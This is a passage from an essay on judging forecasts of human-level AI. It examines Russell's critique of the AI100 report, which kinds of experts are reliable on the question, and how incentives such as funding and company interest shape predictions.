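Etzioni was also on the panel that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that publishes a report every five years. The panel's 17 members included Rodney Brooks, many other computer scientists, and a few specialists in law, economics and policy. They wrote in their overview that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

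Russell criticised this sentence in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in an article adapted from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. To his knowledge, it was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly taken the view that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible". He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The physicist Max Tegmark had read the sentence similarly when the report appeared. *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a news article reposted by gotcha!, quotes him as saying that the claim that superhuman robots are "probably impossible" is controversial.

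The sentence partly supports Russell, because calling something probably impossible is a stronger claim than calling it far off. But he left out "probably" and replaced "race of superhuman robots" with human-level AI of any kind. The panel was contrasting real AI with the frightening machines in films. Someone could doubt that robots will ever become a race with their own purposes and still expect a computer to do any job that a person can.

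The rest of the report counts against Russell's reading. The panel placed a pocket calculator and the human brain on a single spectrum, and called the difference between them "not one of kind, but of scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". It added that this view gives the brain no special status. People who thought machines could never reach the brain's level would be unlikely to hold this view.

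The panel's other doubts were mostly about timing. It wrote that no machine had lasting goals of its own, and that nobody was likely to build one "in the near future". It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation, but expected AI to spread gradually into almost every kind of work. It suggested that "our artificially intelligent 'children'" should perhaps support us one day, as children in traditional societies support their ageing parents. A year later, Brooks wrote that AGI was "of course" possible in principle.

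The report as a whole therefore does not support the claim that human-level AI is impossible. It contains one careless sentence about robots like those in films, and Russell is right that the panel gave no argument for it. He suspected that the motive was tribalism, with AI researchers uniting to defend their field against what they saw as attacks. His explanation is a guess, although Etzioni did tell the press that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

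Russell's complaint is also some evidence that AI researchers rarely call AI impossible in public. He had worked in the field for decades and knew of no earlier example. His memory may have been incomplete, since Trenchard More came close to saying so in 2006. Of Etzioni's 80 fellows, 20 had just answered "never", but anonymously.

### Who knows what

AI engineers know which methods people have tried and where current systems fail, so they are good judges of what the next year or two may bring. Predicting human-level machines is a different skill. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which mostly takes work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Publishers' release dates for video games, which depend mostly on grind, are often too optimistic but rarely ridiculous.

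Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. In 2012 they thought that the long time it had gone unsolved was some evidence that a solution was not close, though they warned that any estimate would need very wide margins. The proof came in November 2026, and VentureBeat reported that AI systems had helped with it. An engineer who predicts human-level machines by a certain date therefore also needs to show that the remaining work requires only effort and no new insight.

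Cognitive scientists know more than most engineers about how people learn concepts or understand a sentence. This helps them design tests that a machine can't pass by a shortcut, as Melanie Mitchell has done, but they can't tell from this knowledge how soon engineers will build a machine that passes.

Philosophers are most useful when a critic says that AI is impossible, because they are trained to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Putnam and Whiteley found serious faults in the argument from Gödel's theorem this way. But the computer scientist Guerzhoy found the main fault in van Rooij and colleagues' proof, which depends on technical details that many philosophers would miss.

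An argument that sets out all its premises should be judged without regard to its author's reputation. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether it would seem better or worse if the author were the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Reputation matters more when a prediction rests on experience that the forecaster can't fully explain, but even then it can mislead. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth organisers ought to have been far more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but that Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

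Trained forecasters are practised at expressing uncertainty, and many have a public record. But most of that record comes from questions that are settled within a few years, and forecasters did worse than AI experts even on one such question, about the Olympiad gold medal.

Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of expertise because they think people disagree about AI's future partly for reasons that have little to do with technology. For example, people have different expectations about long-run innovation, a subject that economists and historians study. Fisher and Severini cite work by economists suggesting that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. If so, better tools may speed up discovery less than many engineers expect.

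Specialists in long-term change make mistakes too. Theodore Modis, who may have fitted more growth curves than anyone else, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%. It is now above 90% in the United States.

### What people gain from their predictions

Staff at AI laboratories have information that nobody else has, because they work with unreleased models. Apart from this information, they have other reasons to expect rapid progress. Their companies need investors and customers, many employees own shares, and people who think AI will matter enormously are more likely to apply to work there.

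Other people can also gain from bold forecasts. Think tanks and universities sell expertise, and governments want more of it when a technology seems both powerful and dangerous. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses some company heads of exaggerating the dangers to get regulation that would keep out new competitors. Academic researchers need grants, and Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory and admitted in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

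Winston made this admission because he feared that the new enthusiasm for AI would end in disappointment. Researchers who remember an AI winter have good reason to sound cautious, since they may lose their funding if the public feels misled. Caution also protects a scientist's reputation, because colleagues tend to remember a failed prediction of success longer than one of delay. Critics outside the field can gain too, because a confident attack on a fashionable technology attracts readers and invitations to speak.

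People can easily invent a motive for any forecast, but researchers can sometimes test whether the motive had any effect. One popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, seems to be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, and only 12 of the dates were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

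A forecaster's motives are a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but they don't show that it is false. A company may have a financial interest in saying that its models are improving quickly, and the claim may still be true. Readers can give more weight to statements that would leave the speaker worse off if they were wrong, such as Marcus's bets, and to admissions against the speaker's interests, such as Winston's.

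An AI laboratory's staff can expect much more from AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic compared surveys of its employees and of American adults. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed, however, about what AI could already do.

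Ignorance of today's AI therefore can't explain most of the gap. The employees may have been right to expect more because they had seen unreleased models and watched earlier ones improve. They may also have joined the company because they already expected a lot from AI, or have come to share their colleagues' opinions. The survey can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show how many Americans think AI will never make such a discovery, since someone who doubts that it will happen by 2030 may still expect it by 2035.

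Anthropic polled both groups in August, before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, those results make the employees' forecast look better than the public's.
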